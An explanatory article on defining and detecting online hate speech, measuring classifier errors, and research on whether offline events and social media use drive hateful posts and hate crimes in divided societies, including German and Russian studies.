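# Online hate speech, ethnic violence and automated detection in divided societies

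## What are hate speech, hate crime and automated detection?

Hate speech is speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or origin. On social media it ranges from slurs in a comment thread to invented stories about a neighbouring community. It harms the people it targets, and many researchers suspect that it also helps cause violence, a suspicion older than the internet. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, a research group founded by Susan Benesch, scholars generally agree that speech helped catalyse the Rwandan genocide of 1994. An international tribunal convicted a newspaper editor and two radio executives of inciting it. Critics have since made similar accusations against Facebook and WhatsApp, especially in countries where ethnic or religious groups have fought before.

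By 2018, about 1.47 billion people were logging on to Facebook every day, far more than human moderators could follow. Platforms therefore rely on automated detection, software that estimates whether a post breaks the rules and can then remove it, hide it or send it to a person for review.

### Hate speech and hate crime

Most countries outlaw related acts, such as incitement to hatred, but not "hate speech" as such. Researchers, companies and international bodies are the main users of the wider term. The United Nations uses it for any communication that attacks people, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of who they are.

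A hate crime is a criminal offence motivated by hostility to the victim's group. In *Mapping the scientific knowledge and approaches to defining and measuring hate crime*, a systematic review of definitions for the Campbell Collaboration, Vergani, Perry and colleagues (2024) distinguish hate crime from hate speech by whether the act would still be a crime without the hate. Arson is a crime whatever the reason for it, so burning down a mosque out of hostility to Muslims is a hate crime. A post that cheers the fire is hate speech, and whether it is illegal depends on the country.

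Definitions of hate crime differ on how to recognise the hate. The "animus" model requires that the offender acted out of prejudice. The "discriminatory selection" model requires only that the offender chose the victim because of the victim's group, for any reason. It would cover a thief who robs only migrants because he expects them to carry cash and avoid the police. The "demonstration" model requires only that the offender showed hostility, for instance by shouting a slur. Vergani and colleagues found 159 definitions of hate crime in research and in organisations' reports. Of these, 74% used animus, 42% used discriminatory selection and 9% used demonstration, with some using more than one model.

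Police statistics reflect these differences. British police record an offence as a hate crime if the victim or anyone else perceives it that way, American police generally require objective signs of bias, and German police record hate crimes under politically motivated crime. Many victims also never report the offence. National totals are therefore a poor basis for comparing countries, though figures recorded consistently within one country can still show change over time.

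Such series often jump after a trigger event. This is an offline event, such as an attack, an election or a rumour of a killing, that is followed by a rise in hate speech or violence. The term describes only the order of events, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the event caused the rise.

### Incitement in international law

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), one of the main UN human rights treaties, obliges states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Camden Principles, which the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 drew up with legal experts, define incitement narrowly, as statements about a group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech*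 notes that direct and public incitement to genocide is a separate international crime under the Genocide Convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court.

The main guide to applying Article 20 is the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of recommendations, not binding on courts, that a group of experts adopted in Morocco in October 2012. The full text is in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the High Commissioner's office (OHCHR). The plan distinguishes offensive expression that is criminal, expression that may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and expression that is worrying but warrants no legal sanction. It proposes a six-part test for the criminal category.

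Suppose that two groups, the Kelsh and the Dovari, share a town and fought each other five years ago. A rumour is going round that Dovari men have killed a Kelsh boy. A Kelsh shopkeeper with 9,000 followers posts on a public page: "The Dovari have been buying petrol all week. On Friday they will burn our market with us inside. We must be ready before they are." The story is false, but the shopkeeper believes it. A court using the Rabat test would weigh:

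- Context: the earlier fighting and the rumour both point towards incitement.
- Speaker: what counts is standing with the audience. A shopkeeper has a little, a bishop or militia commander much more.
- Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough. A frightened person who wants the neighbours to bolt their doors does not have the required intent.
- Content and form: the court looks at how provocative and direct the words are. The last sentence could be a warning or a call to strike first.
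- Extent: the page is public and the post can spread. The court may also consider whether readers had the means to act.
- Likelihood, including imminence: no attack has to follow, but there must be a reasonable probability that the words would incite one, and fairly directly. Naming Friday makes this easier to establish.

OHCHR (2022) adds in a one-page summary that a statement must meet all six parts, which the plan itself does not state. On that reading, without intent, the shopkeeper has committed no crime. A man who made up the petrol story to start a massacre could post the same three sentences and be guilty. The state might still restrict the shopkeeper's post without treating it as incitement. UN guidance reproduced by the Carter Center permits this under Article 19 of the same treaty if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public order, and is necessary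 and proportionate.

### The same post under a platform's rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies a different standard. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people based on protected characteristics, including race, ethnicity, national origin, caste and religious affiliation. The more severe of its two tiers includes slurs, comparisons with animals or disease, and allegations that a group's members are violent criminals. Calls for exclusion and most insults fall in the lower tier.

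A moderator could reasonably remove the petrol post as an allegation of violent criminality against an ethnic group. The shopkeeper's sincerity would be no defence, since the policy makes allowance for intention mainly when someone repeats hateful words to condemn or report them, or reclaims a slur. But if the post had begun "A gang of Dovari", it would probably have fallen outside the tier, which exempts content about less than half of a group. The danger to Dovari families on Friday would be much the same. (Meta deals with specific threats and calls for violence under another policy, which might catch the last sentence.)

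The policy tells reviewers to consider elections, ongoing conflict, recent violence against the group and the authority of the speaker. This instruction is in a clause about attacks on concepts and institutions, such as a religion, and not in the two tiers about attacks on people.

Platform rules also change. An earlier version of Meta's policy banned expressions including "I hate" and "I despise", but the current list omits them. The number of violating posts can therefore fall because the rules changed.

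### The same post in a research dataset

Researchers who train or test detection software need posts that people have already labelled as hateful or not. These annotators usually work from a written definition, which can determine the label they choose. Vergani and colleagues distinguish three kinds of definition. "Formal" definitions are based on the character of the words and ideas, and annotators using one might well label the petrol post as not hateful, because it contains no slur, insult or animal comparison. "Teleological" definitions are based on purpose, so annotators would have to guess what the shopkeeper wanted. "Consequentialist" definitions are based on effects, so the post would probably count as hateful because it could get people killed.

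In research and organisations' reports, 53% of the definitions of hate speech and related concepts were formal (based on what the words are like), 36% were teleological (based on what the speaker is trying to do) and 14% were consequentialist (based on the speech's effects). Among hate speech laws, 69% were teleological and 28% formal. Software trained on researchers' labels is therefore an unreliable guide to what is illegal.

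The review also found disagreement about protected characteristics. It collected 423 original definitions from research and reports and another 83 from legislation. Of the 423, 29% named no protected characteristic, and only 59% mentioned ethnic or religious identity. Of 5,267 documents about hate crime, hate speech or similar behaviour, 41% contained neither a definition nor a measurement tool. Computer scientists and social scientists also cited little of each other's work. On average, a technical paper cited 33 computer science papers and nine social science papers, while a social science paper cited 24 from its own field and five technical papers.

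All of this evidence comes from ten Western countries, and the automated tools in the review handled only English and a few other European languages. It does not directly show how these terms are defined in Myanmar, Ethiopia or Nigeria. *The State of Evidence in Digital Hate Research* (Matthes, Koban and colleagues, 2026) examined 206 earlier reviews and again found a lack of conceptual clarity and repeated calls for research outside the West.

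### Dangerous speech

Benesch proposed a category, dangerous speech, that avoids some of these problems by starting from the harm. It covers any expression that can make the people who hear or see it more likely to take part in or condone violence against another group, where violence means physical harm to people. The speech need not express hatred, and it often works through fear. It also need not be malicious. *Defusing Hate* (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2016) gives the example of a false rumour of attack, which can make violence look like self-defence. The petrol post fits the description of dangerous speech closely, however a court or an annotator would classify it.

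Analysts judge how dangerous speech is by considering five elements, one of which is the message. The Dangerous Speech Project lists recurring patterns, or "hallmarks", in such messages. These include describing people as vermin or disease, warning that they threaten the group's purity, claiming that they attack its women and girls, and accusing moderates of disloyalty. Another hallmark is "accusation in a mirror", in which speakers accuse the enemy of the violence they hope to see against it. The shopkeeper's post has the same form, but without that intent. A hallmark alone does not make a message dangerous.

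The audience matters as much, and analysts consider its most susceptible members. Fear, economic hardship or repeated rumours can prepare people to believe the worst. The speaker's influence may come from office, fame or friendship, and a "second speaker" who passes on or distorts someone else's material can do more damage than its author. In 2017 a clip of a staged kidnapping, filmed by a Pakistani charity to warn about child abduction, circulated on WhatsApp in India without the ending in which the child comes home safely. Mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018 as rumours of this kind spread. The medium affects reach, repetition and trust. Several Kenyans told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, and one in their mother tongue with their hearts.

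The remaining element, context, covers the history between the groups, the laws that favour one of them, and any competition over land or water. Speech can be dangerous without every element, as an anonymous leaflet can be, but it always requires an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience.

The result is a judgement of degree, which the project calls an educated guess. The project accepts that observers can rarely know whether speech caused a particular act of violence. *Countering hate speech* (2021) adds that even when speech increases hatred, moral, political and legal inhibitions can keep people from acting on it. The reasoning can also become circular if an analyst calls a speech dangerous because a massacre followed, then uses the massacre as evidence that dangerous speech leads to violence.

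### Ethnically divided societies

In an ethnically divided society, politics is organised around ethnic or religious identity, which shapes how people vote and who gets land, jobs or citizenship. There has also been recent violence between the groups, or there is a real risk of it. Many countries with several ethnic groups are not divided in this sense.

The same words carry more risk there for several reasons. Past attacks weaken the psychological barriers to new ones and make warnings of attack easier to believe. The state may also have shown which group it will not protect. In Pakistan, the law and clerics treat Ahmadis, a religious minority, as blasphemers, and in 2014 a teenager walked into a police station and shot dead an Ahmadi man in custody. History can also give an ordinary word a threatening meaning. In the violence after Kenya's presidential election of December 2007, some Kalenjin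 speakers called Kikuyu people *madoadoa*, "spots", that had to be removed. Nobody could recognise that threat from a dictionary, and a list of banned words drawn up elsewhere would not include the word.

### The path of a post through moderation

Soon after a post appears, software scores how likely it is to break a rule. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that could remove a post by itself when a violation was nearly certain. Less certain cases went to human reviewers, ordered by how fast the post was spreading, how severe the harm might be and how likely a violation was. Users can also report a post, but this does not guarantee that a person will read it. Meta explains that its system automatically decides whether to act when its technology can analyse the content.

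Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes thousands of human reviewers who handle content that its technology misses or cannot decide on. Their share of the work is shrinking. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would cut back on outside moderation contractors, and it was testing tools built on large language models (LLMs), according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). An LLM is a general-purpose text model. A moderator can give it the written policy and ask whether a post breaks that policy. Meta said people would still review some content, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company has begun deploying the more advanced systems.

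Platforms remove posts that break their rules. They can also demote a post, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Meta does this with material that it considers a problem but that doesn't violate its policies. The author can usually appeal, and a few disputed cases go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions. Timing matters as much as the decision itself for the petrol post, since removing it on Saturday would be correct but too late.

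### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

The score comes from a text classifier, a program that uses patterns from labelled examples to assign a text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. The classifier can flag a harmless post (a false positive) or pass a hateful one (a false negative). When a platform acts on these errors, false positives lead to over-enforcement, the removal of posts that break no rule, and false negatives lead to under-enforcement, which leaves violating posts up.

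Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The base rate is the share of posts that are hateful before any filtering, here 1%.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,820 | 9,840 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 80 out of 160, or 50%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and reduces precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.62 here. Accuracy would be misleading because this classifier classifies 99% of the posts correctly, but so does a program that flags nothing.

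Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. On a test set where 5,000 of the 10,000 posts were hateful, the same classifier, with the same error rates, would correctly flag 4,000 posts and wrongly flag about 40. Precision would rise to 99% and F1 to 0.88. Researchers often raise the share of hateful posts in their test sets because such posts are otherwise scarce, and the resulting scores can greatly overstate how well a classifier would perform on a live platform.

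All these figures measure agreement with the annotators' labels. If the annotators had followed a formal definition and marked the petrol post as harmless, a classifier that also marked it as harmless would count as correct.

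## Do events offline set off online hate?

Offline events often set off online hate. Researchers have recorded jumps in online hate after terrorist attacks, a police killing, an assassination and an election. Most faded within days or weeks, though one lasted for months. Some shocking events drew almost no reaction. The research mostly covers English-language posts about events that made the news in Western countries, and only some of it can show that the event caused the jump.

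### How large the rises are

The broadest study, *Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023), followed 1,150 "hate communities" on six platforms from June 2019 to December 2020. A community, such as a Facebook page or a Telegram channel, qualified if at least two of its 20 most recent posts contained hate speech or supported fascism. Facebook, Instagram and the Russian network VKontakte had rules against hate speech and enforced them to varying degrees, while Gab, Telegram and 4Chan moderated less. The team collected 59 million English-language posts.

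Four trained annotators labelled 31,323 posts for seven types of hate speech: race, gender, religion, immigration, antisemitism, gender identity or sexual orientation, and ethnicity or nationalism. A post could contain several types or none. The researchers used 26,354 of these posts to train a separate classifier for each type and kept the other 4,969 for testing. The best of the eight designs they compared was a neural network using BERT, a language model that turns words into numbers according to their context. Its accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 98.3%. Accuracy can be misleading when hate is rare, but people who checked the output also found it reliable.

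The team then looked for the largest breaks in the daily counts and read 500 hateful posts from around each one to see what people were reacting to. They identified four events, all in 2020.

| Event | Rise in hateful posts |
|---|---|
| US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, January | Religion 90%, antisemitism 65% |
| Refugees gathering at the Turkish–Greek border, February | Immigration (large), little change in other types |
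| Police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, May, and the protests that followed | Race 250%, gender identity or sexual orientation 75%, ethnicity and nationalism 60%, gender 50%, antisemitism 40% |
| US elections, November | Gender identity or sexual orientation over 100%, immigration 50%, later also gender |

The baseline was the average for the week before the event or, for the election, the level a month earlier. The first two rises faded fairly quickly, but racist posts were still at about double the baseline at the end of the year, seven months after Floyd's death. In the Facebook communities, racist posts increased tenfold within days and were still at five times the baseline a month later. VKontakte users hardly reacted.

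Because the researchers started with the spikes and looked for events behind them, their results do not show how often an event produces a spike. When police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor, a Black woman, in her home in March 2020, the same communities barely discussed it. Lupu and colleagues suspect that media attention explains part of the difference, since the national press largely ignored Taylor's death until the Floyd protests. The results also come from communities where hate was already common, and ordinary users may react differently.

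### How long hate lasts and who posts it

In May 2013 two men murdered Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in Woolwich, London. Williams and Burnap (2015), in *Cyberhate on Social Media in the Aftermath of Woolwich*, collected tweets containing the word "Woolwich" for the next 15 days. Excluding retweets, there were 210,807. Their classifier, which they had trained on human-labelled tweets from the same aftermath, flagged 1,878 (0.9%) as hateful towards ethnic or religious groups. Its precision was 0.77, so about 430 of those may have been wrongly flagged.

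Hateful tweets peaked soon after the murder and fell sharply over the next four days. Milder ones, such as "send them home", peaked again on the sixth day, when the far-right English Defence League marched in London. Chains of retweets carrying extreme hate died out within 20 to 24 hours, and those carrying milder hate within 36 to 42 hours. Other things being equal, a hateful tweet received about 45% fewer retweets than one without hate.

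The odds of posting hate were 3.8 times as high for far-right accounts as for ordinary accounts, but there were few far-right accounts. Accounts that did not belong to the media, the police or political groups posted 95% of the hateful tweets and about 94% of all the tweets.

The study is better evidence of how online hate declines than of how it rises. Williams and Burnap had no tweets from before the murder, so they could not verify an increase, as they acknowledge. Some of the decline may also reflect a change in vocabulary, since people can keep abusing Muslims after they stop typing "Woolwich".

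Other work on Twitter also found short-lived effects. *Hostility on Twitter in the Aftermath of Terror Attacks* (2024) found that the impact of an attack diminishes after about seven days. The rise in hostility came partly from users changing how they tweeted and partly from a change in who was tweeting. *Online influence, offline violence* (2019) describes an interrupted time series analysis of tweets around the 2016 US election, a method that compares the level and trend of a series before and after a known date. The analysis found a spike in hate speech but no significant lasting increase.

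### Estimating what would have happened without the attack

In a before-and-after comparison, an existing trend can look like the effect of an event. To account for this, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, estimated how much hate speech there would have been without each attack. They studied 13 attacks between March 2016 and June 2017, eight by Islamist terrorists and five that they classed as Islamophobic. Their data were about 150 million messages from Reddit and a 10% sample of Twitter, containing terms associated with hate speech or with opposition to it.

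For each term, a statistical model predicted daily use in the week after an attack. It drew on the previous 11 weeks, the same period a year earlier and another period about five months earlier. It also used general measures of activity that the attacks had not visibly affected, such as the daily number of news articles. The estimated effect was the gap between observed and predicted use:

effect = 100 × (observed total − predicted total) ÷ predicted total

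After Islamist attacks, the average effect for hate terms about Muslims was +3.0 on Twitter and +2.9 on Reddit. The effect was larger for terms that threatened or intimidated Muslims and Arabs, at +10.1 on Twitter and +6.2 on Reddit, although the Twitter estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 18.9). Terms used to oppose hate also rose, by 1.8 on Twitter and 2.9 on Reddit.

These percentages understate the changes in use because the researchers added 1,000 to every daily count to stop rare terms from producing absurd results. If a term was predicted to appear 100 times a day and appeared 200 times, its use was double the prediction, but the formula would give (1,200 − 1,100) ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The direction of the effects is therefore more informative than their size.

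Attacks on Muslims did not produce a consistent response. Use of threatening terms fell on both platforms after a shooting in Olathe, Kansas, and rose after the attack near a mosque in Finsbury Park, London. Across all five attacks, it rose on Reddit but not on Twitter. Timing may explain some of this. The Portland train attack came four days after the Manchester Arena bombing, so the baseline for Portland already included the reaction to Manchester, which would make any further rise harder to detect.

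The design is still the strongest of those described here because it includes an explicit estimate of what would have happened without the event. Its weakness is how it measures hate. Annotators labelled the severity of search terms rather than whole messages, so a user who repeated a threat to condemn it could be counted as making one.

### Hate against groups unconnected with the event

Lupu and colleagues found that hate often spread to groups with no obvious connection to the event. George Floyd's death raised questions about race and policing, but abuse of women, Jews and LGBT people increased too.

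Reading the posts helps explain some of these connections. Antisemitism rose after Soleimani's death because users speculated that Israel was behind it. During the election, users used anti-gay slurs against candidates, parties and voters of all kinds, and aimed some of the misogyny at Kamala Harris, the vice-presidential candidate. A classifier that sorts posts by type of hate would record the anti-gay slurs as hatred of LGBT people, whoever the target was. Lupu and colleagues could not fully explain the spread after Floyd's death.

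*The Breakdown of Anti-Racist Norms* (Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter, 2020) reports a narrower reaction in an experimental online forum that was running when terrorist attacks took place. Hateful comments about refugees increased afterwards, but those about gender rights did not. Seeing other people's anti-immigrant comments also had a considerable influence on what participants wrote after the attacks. The spread to unrelated groups may be more typical of committed hate communities, whose members already have several enemies, than of the general public.

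### More hateful posts or a larger share?

Major events make people post more about everything, so the number of hateful posts can rise while their share of all posts falls. This happened in Lupu and colleagues' data around the 2020 election. After Floyd's death, both the number and the share rose. Over the 19 months, daily posts grew from about 60,000 to 100,000 and hateful ones from about 20,000 to 25,000, so the hateful share fell from roughly a third to a quarter.

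The number of hateful posts matters more to the people they target and to moderators. The share of posts that are hateful is better evidence that a conversation has become more hostile, although it can also change because different people have joined in.

Classifier errors can make online hate appear to increase when it hasn't. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 80 hateful posts and 80 harmless ones. If an election brought ten times as many harmless posts and no additional hate, it would wrongly flag 800. The total flagged would rise from 160 to 880, and a chart of the daily count would appear to show a sharp increase in hate.

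### Evidence from divided societies

Alexandra Siegel's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2015) examined over 7 million Arabic tweets from February to August 2015, during the wars in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Violent events played a key role in spreading both sectarian abuse and messages against it. Internet Monitor's *New Research Delves into the Sunni/Shia Conflict on Twitter* reports that the largest jump in anti-Shia tweets followed the start of the Saudi-led bombing of Yemen and was brief. Tweets opposing sectarianism peaked after the bombing of a Shia mosque in Kuwait.

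Evidence on timing is weaker for Ethiopia. *Normalised and invisible* (Centre for Information Resilience, 2024) compiled 2,058 inflammatory keywords in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna and English, and found 327 million matching posts on Telegram, X and Facebook. Annotators labelled a sample of 7,005 posts. The project was mainly about abuse of women, and 49% of the keywords were gender terms, while 9% were ethnic terms. Even so, 44.5% of the hate speech in the sample was about ethnicity and 30.2% was about gender.

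Women and girls were the largest target (21.1%), followed by Oromos (19.2%) and Amharas (16.8%). Tigrayans accounted for 5.5%. Fighting was under way in the Oromia and Amhara regions at the time, and the annotators noticed that the conflict in Amhara was driving much of the discussion. The Centre for Information Resilience concluded that events offline affect online hate.

That is plausible, but Oromos and Amharas are also Ethiopia's two largest ethnic groups, and might receive the most ethnic abuse in peacetime too. Comparing the same groups before and during the fighting would help settle this, but the researchers' random sample was unsuitable for tracking changes over time. Removed posts are another problem, because 94.6 million of the Telegram results were only notices that a post had violated local laws.

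In *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook*, Nefriana, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined 550,122 posts from July 2023 to June 2024 in 32 Facebook groups, which they classed as hostile to Israel or Jews, to Palestinians or Muslims, or to both sides. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel invaded Gaza, both kinds of one-sided group gained a larger share of the posts. Negative posts became more common in all three categories. The shift towards one-sided groups partly reversed around Israel's withdrawal from Khan Yunis in April 2024.

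These results concern shares and tone, so they do not show whether the volume of hate rose. A negative post may express grief or report a bombing rather than hate. The choice of events also favoured a match, because Nefriana and colleagues dropped the Yemen airstrikes after seeing few major changes around them and added two events that often coincided with changes. In the groups hostile to Israel or Jews, religious topics overtook politics about two weeks before 7 October, too early for the attack to explain the shift. The researchers present the overlap in time as a possible correlation, not as proof of cause.

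### Why trigger events complicate claims about violence

Attacks can also lead to hate crimes. Williams and Burnap cite research that counted 481 anti-Islamic hate crimes in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 58% of them within two weeks. Neither Facebook nor Twitter existed then. Since an event can increase violence without social media, a rise in online hate at the same time may be another effect of the event (a confounder, in statistical terms) rather than a cause of the violence.

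Suppose the town shared by the Kelsh and the Dovari normally has 100 hateful posts and one assault a week. Twice a year, a rumour of a killing spreads, and for a week there are 1,000 hateful posts and ten assaults. Over the year, posts and assaults would rise and fall together almost perfectly. This would be true even if every attacker had heard the rumour in the market and none owned a phone, in which case deleting the posts would prevent no assaults. The figures could be exactly the same if some attackers had learned of the rumour from the posts.

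Showing that the posts came first also does not prove that they caused the violence. People can write a post in seconds but may need days to gather a mob, so online hate would tend to precede violence even if the rumour had caused both separately. Press coverage could also contribute to both. In the Woolwich data, the odds of extreme hate rose by a factor of about 1.3 for every 100 additional headlines, and the same headlines may have angered people who never used Twitter.

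Offline violence can change online speech. After anti-Muslim riots in the Sydney suburb of Cronulla in 2005, an Australian far-right forum became more blatantly anti-Muslim, according to research described in *The effects of local socio-political events on group cohesion in online far-right communities*. Olteanu and colleagues say their results support fears of a feedback loop between violence and online hate, but they measured only the effect of violence on speech. Lupu and colleagues nevertheless cite the Olteanu paper among their evidence that online hate predicts hate crime.

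To test whether online hate also leads to violence offline, researchers need places where exposure to that hate differed for reasons other than the event itself. One way is to compare towns that received the same news but used social media to different degrees.

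## Does online hate speech cause hate crime?

Social media can probably increase hate crime in places where hostility to a group is already strong. The best evidence comes from Germany and Russia, where economists found ways to separate the effect of a platform from other differences between towns. The evidence that hateful posts themselves cause the attacks is weaker, because these studies measured how many people in a town used a platform, not what the attackers had read. The studies also cover attacks by individuals and small groups, not organised violence between communities.

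### Comparing German municipalities

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) asked whether attacks on refugees rose most in areas with many Facebook users when anti-refugee hostility on the platform was highest. The figures here are from their May 2019 draft, and the final article appeared in 2021.

Müller and Schwarz took their record of attacks from two organisations that support refugees, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl. It lists 3,335 incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, including 2,226 cases of property damage, 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. They calculated the number of attacks per refugee in each of 4,466 municipalities for each of 111 weeks.

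Müller and Schwarz measured hostility using the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's largest far-right party. Anyone could post on the page, and the party published no rules against hateful comments. Each week, they counted the posts that contained the word *Flüchtling* (refugee). The weekly count ranged from 2 to 259. It measures how much people on the page were talking about refugees, and some of the posts may not have been hateful. But when Müller and Schwarz read the posts, they found that the overwhelming majority agreed with the party. One suggested that the arrival of refugees might be a plot to exterminate German genes.

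Facebook use was harder to measure because there were no survey figures for areas smaller than Germany's 16 states. The researchers identified 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the AfD page, and found a publicly listed place of residence for 39,632 of them. They then divided the number of these users in each municipality, which averaged only about eight, by its population.

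Attacks were more common in weeks with many refugee posts and in municipalities with AfD page users. Neither pattern is good evidence about Facebook. The same news could prompt both posts and attacks, and a town with many far-right residents would probably have more of both. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at the combination of the two. Take two imaginary towns:

| | Week with few refugee posts | Week with many refugee posts | Rise |
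|---|---|---|---|
| Town with few page users | 2 attacks | 4 attacks | 2 |
| Town with many page users | 3 attacks | 7 attacks | 4 |

The town with many users always has more attacks, perhaps because more neo-Nazis live there. Both towns have more attacks when there are many posts, perhaps because of the news. The method sets both of these differences aside and estimates only the additional rise in the town with many users, here two attacks. In simplified form, the model is:

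attacks per refugee = β × (page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + municipality effect + week effect + controls + error

The municipality effect removes anything constant about a place, and the week effect removes anything that affected the whole country equally. β measures the additional rise.

The estimate was positive and statistically significant. Müller and Schwarz illustrate its size with Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about one standard deviation in page users per resident. If weekly refugee posts rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, attacks would rise more in the city with more users, and the extra increase would equal 35% of the average attack rate.

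Several results make it less likely that places with many AfD users on Facebook simply have many people who turn violent when refugees are in the news. The AfD's vote share did not predict a similar rise once the model included users of its Facebook page. Adding all 29 local characteristics, including past neo-Nazi murders, newspaper sales and broadband access, reduced the estimate by just under a quarter. Müller and Schwarz also found similar results when they measured Facebook use by the number of people active on the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular in every region and social class.

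Posts on the AfD's page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not significantly predict attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks weakened when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship drew attention away from refugees. Towns with many Facebook users could still differ from other towns in some unmeasured way, so the researchers studied outages.

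### What the outages can show

A Facebook outage keeps people off the site without changing who lives in a town or what they think of refugees. If Facebook contributes to attacks, the additional rise in attacks in towns with many users should shrink or disappear during an outage.

Müller and Schwarz identified local internet outages from user reports to the German technology site Heise Online. After excluding those shorter than 24 hours, they classed 313 cases as severe, each covering one municipality in one week. They also found news reports of eight large Facebook outages that affected the whole country. Attacks were about 70% below average during the severe internet outages and about 40% below average in weeks with a Facebook outage.

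The 40% figure compares outage weeks with other weeks, so anything else unusual about the outage weeks could have affected it. The comparison between towns is more useful. In normal weeks, the estimated additional rise was 0.398, and a Facebook outage reduced it by 0.327, to 0.071. The reduction was significant at the 10% level, or at the 5% level with all the controls.

The result for internet outages is odder, because they reduced the additional rise by more than five times its normal size. Müller and Schwarz explain that these outages cut people off from social media completely, but that should reduce Facebook's effect to zero, not reverse it. A more likely explanation is that there were too few attacks to study. At the average rate for all municipalities, 313 municipality-weeks would contain only about two attacks, so a handful of incidents could change the estimate considerably.

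To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers assigned 313 imaginary internet outages at random and repeated the analysis 500 times. In 97% of the runs, the imaginary outages produced a weaker statistical result than the real ones. For Facebook outages, the figure was 95%.

Posts and comments on the AfD page from the affected municipalities fell during internet outages, so at least some users did not switch to their phones. To check whether outages had kept attacks from being reported, Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis using only incidents confirmed by the police or the German parliament, and the results were similar.

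Even with perfect data, this design could only show that Facebook helps turn existing hostility into attacks. Müller and Schwarz call this propagation, and say that social media does not create attacks on refugees "out of thin air". The hostility may come from local politics, family or personal experience, none of which changes during an outage. A University of Warwick summary likewise describes social media as one of many factors.

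The outage design also does not isolate the effect of hate speech, because an outage removes private messages, event pages and ordinary news about refugees along with hateful posts. Deleting only the hateful posts might have a smaller effect. Germany's NetzDG law on removing illegal content provides a more direct test of this.

### The claim that Facebook increased attacks by half

In August 2018 the *New York Times* reported on an earlier draft. The article's most quoted sentence said that attacks on refugees increased by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. Other outlets repeated the claim, including the *New Republic* in "A new study links Facebook use to racial violence".

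Many readers could have taken this to mean that Facebook caused a third or a half of all attacks. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) objected that the figure describes variation between municipalities, not the overall importance of the internet. The researchers had also told the newspaper that they estimated the overall effect at one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence.

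Both figures can be true. Suppose that 80 towns with ordinary Facebook use have 10 attacks each and 20 towns with heavy use have 15 each. Each town with heavy use has 50% more attacks than a town with ordinary use, but the extra 100 attacks are only 9% of the national total of 1,100.

The 35% in the 2019 draft describes how much more attacks rise in one town than in another from a quiet week to a hostile one, and is not a correction of the 50%. None of these percentages is the share of attacks that would disappear if Facebook closed.

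### VK and hate crime in Russia

When researchers compare one week with another, it is hard to tell whether an attack was additional or would have happened later anyway. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues raise this problem with the German research in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019, revised 2024), which instead examines the effect of social media over nine years.

The study concerns VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network. Cities where VK is popular may also be younger, richer or different in other ways, so simply comparing cities with many and few VK users would be misleading. The researchers instead used a part of the network's history that had, by chance, made VK more popular in some cities than in others.

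Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were his fellow students. They came from all over Russia, and their friends and relatives at home tended to join early. Each new user made the network more useful to others, so a city that happened to send more students to the university in those years still had more VK users long afterwards.

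Bursztyn and colleagues used the number of Durov's fellow students from each city as an instrument, a variable that affects how many people use VK but should not affect hate crime in any other way. A city might send many students to Saint Petersburg because it is wealthy or well educated, so the researchers controlled for the number who had studied there several years earlier or later. Those numbers did not significantly predict VK use, which supports the idea that a city's VK use depended on its connection with Durov rather than with the university.

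The study covered 625 cities with more than 20,000 people, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The SOVA Center, an independent Russian organisation, supplied records of murders, beatings, death threats and other violent hate crimes from 2007 to 2015. The researchers measured earlier nationalism by each city's vote for Rodina, an openly nationalist party that won 9.2% nationally in 2003, three years before VK existed.

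VK use had no consistent effect on hate crime across all cities, though the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a large one. The effect depended on earlier nationalism. An increase of 10% in VK users led to an estimated 21.7% more victims of hate crime in the city with the strongest support for Rodina, while the estimated effect was close to zero in the city with the weakest support.

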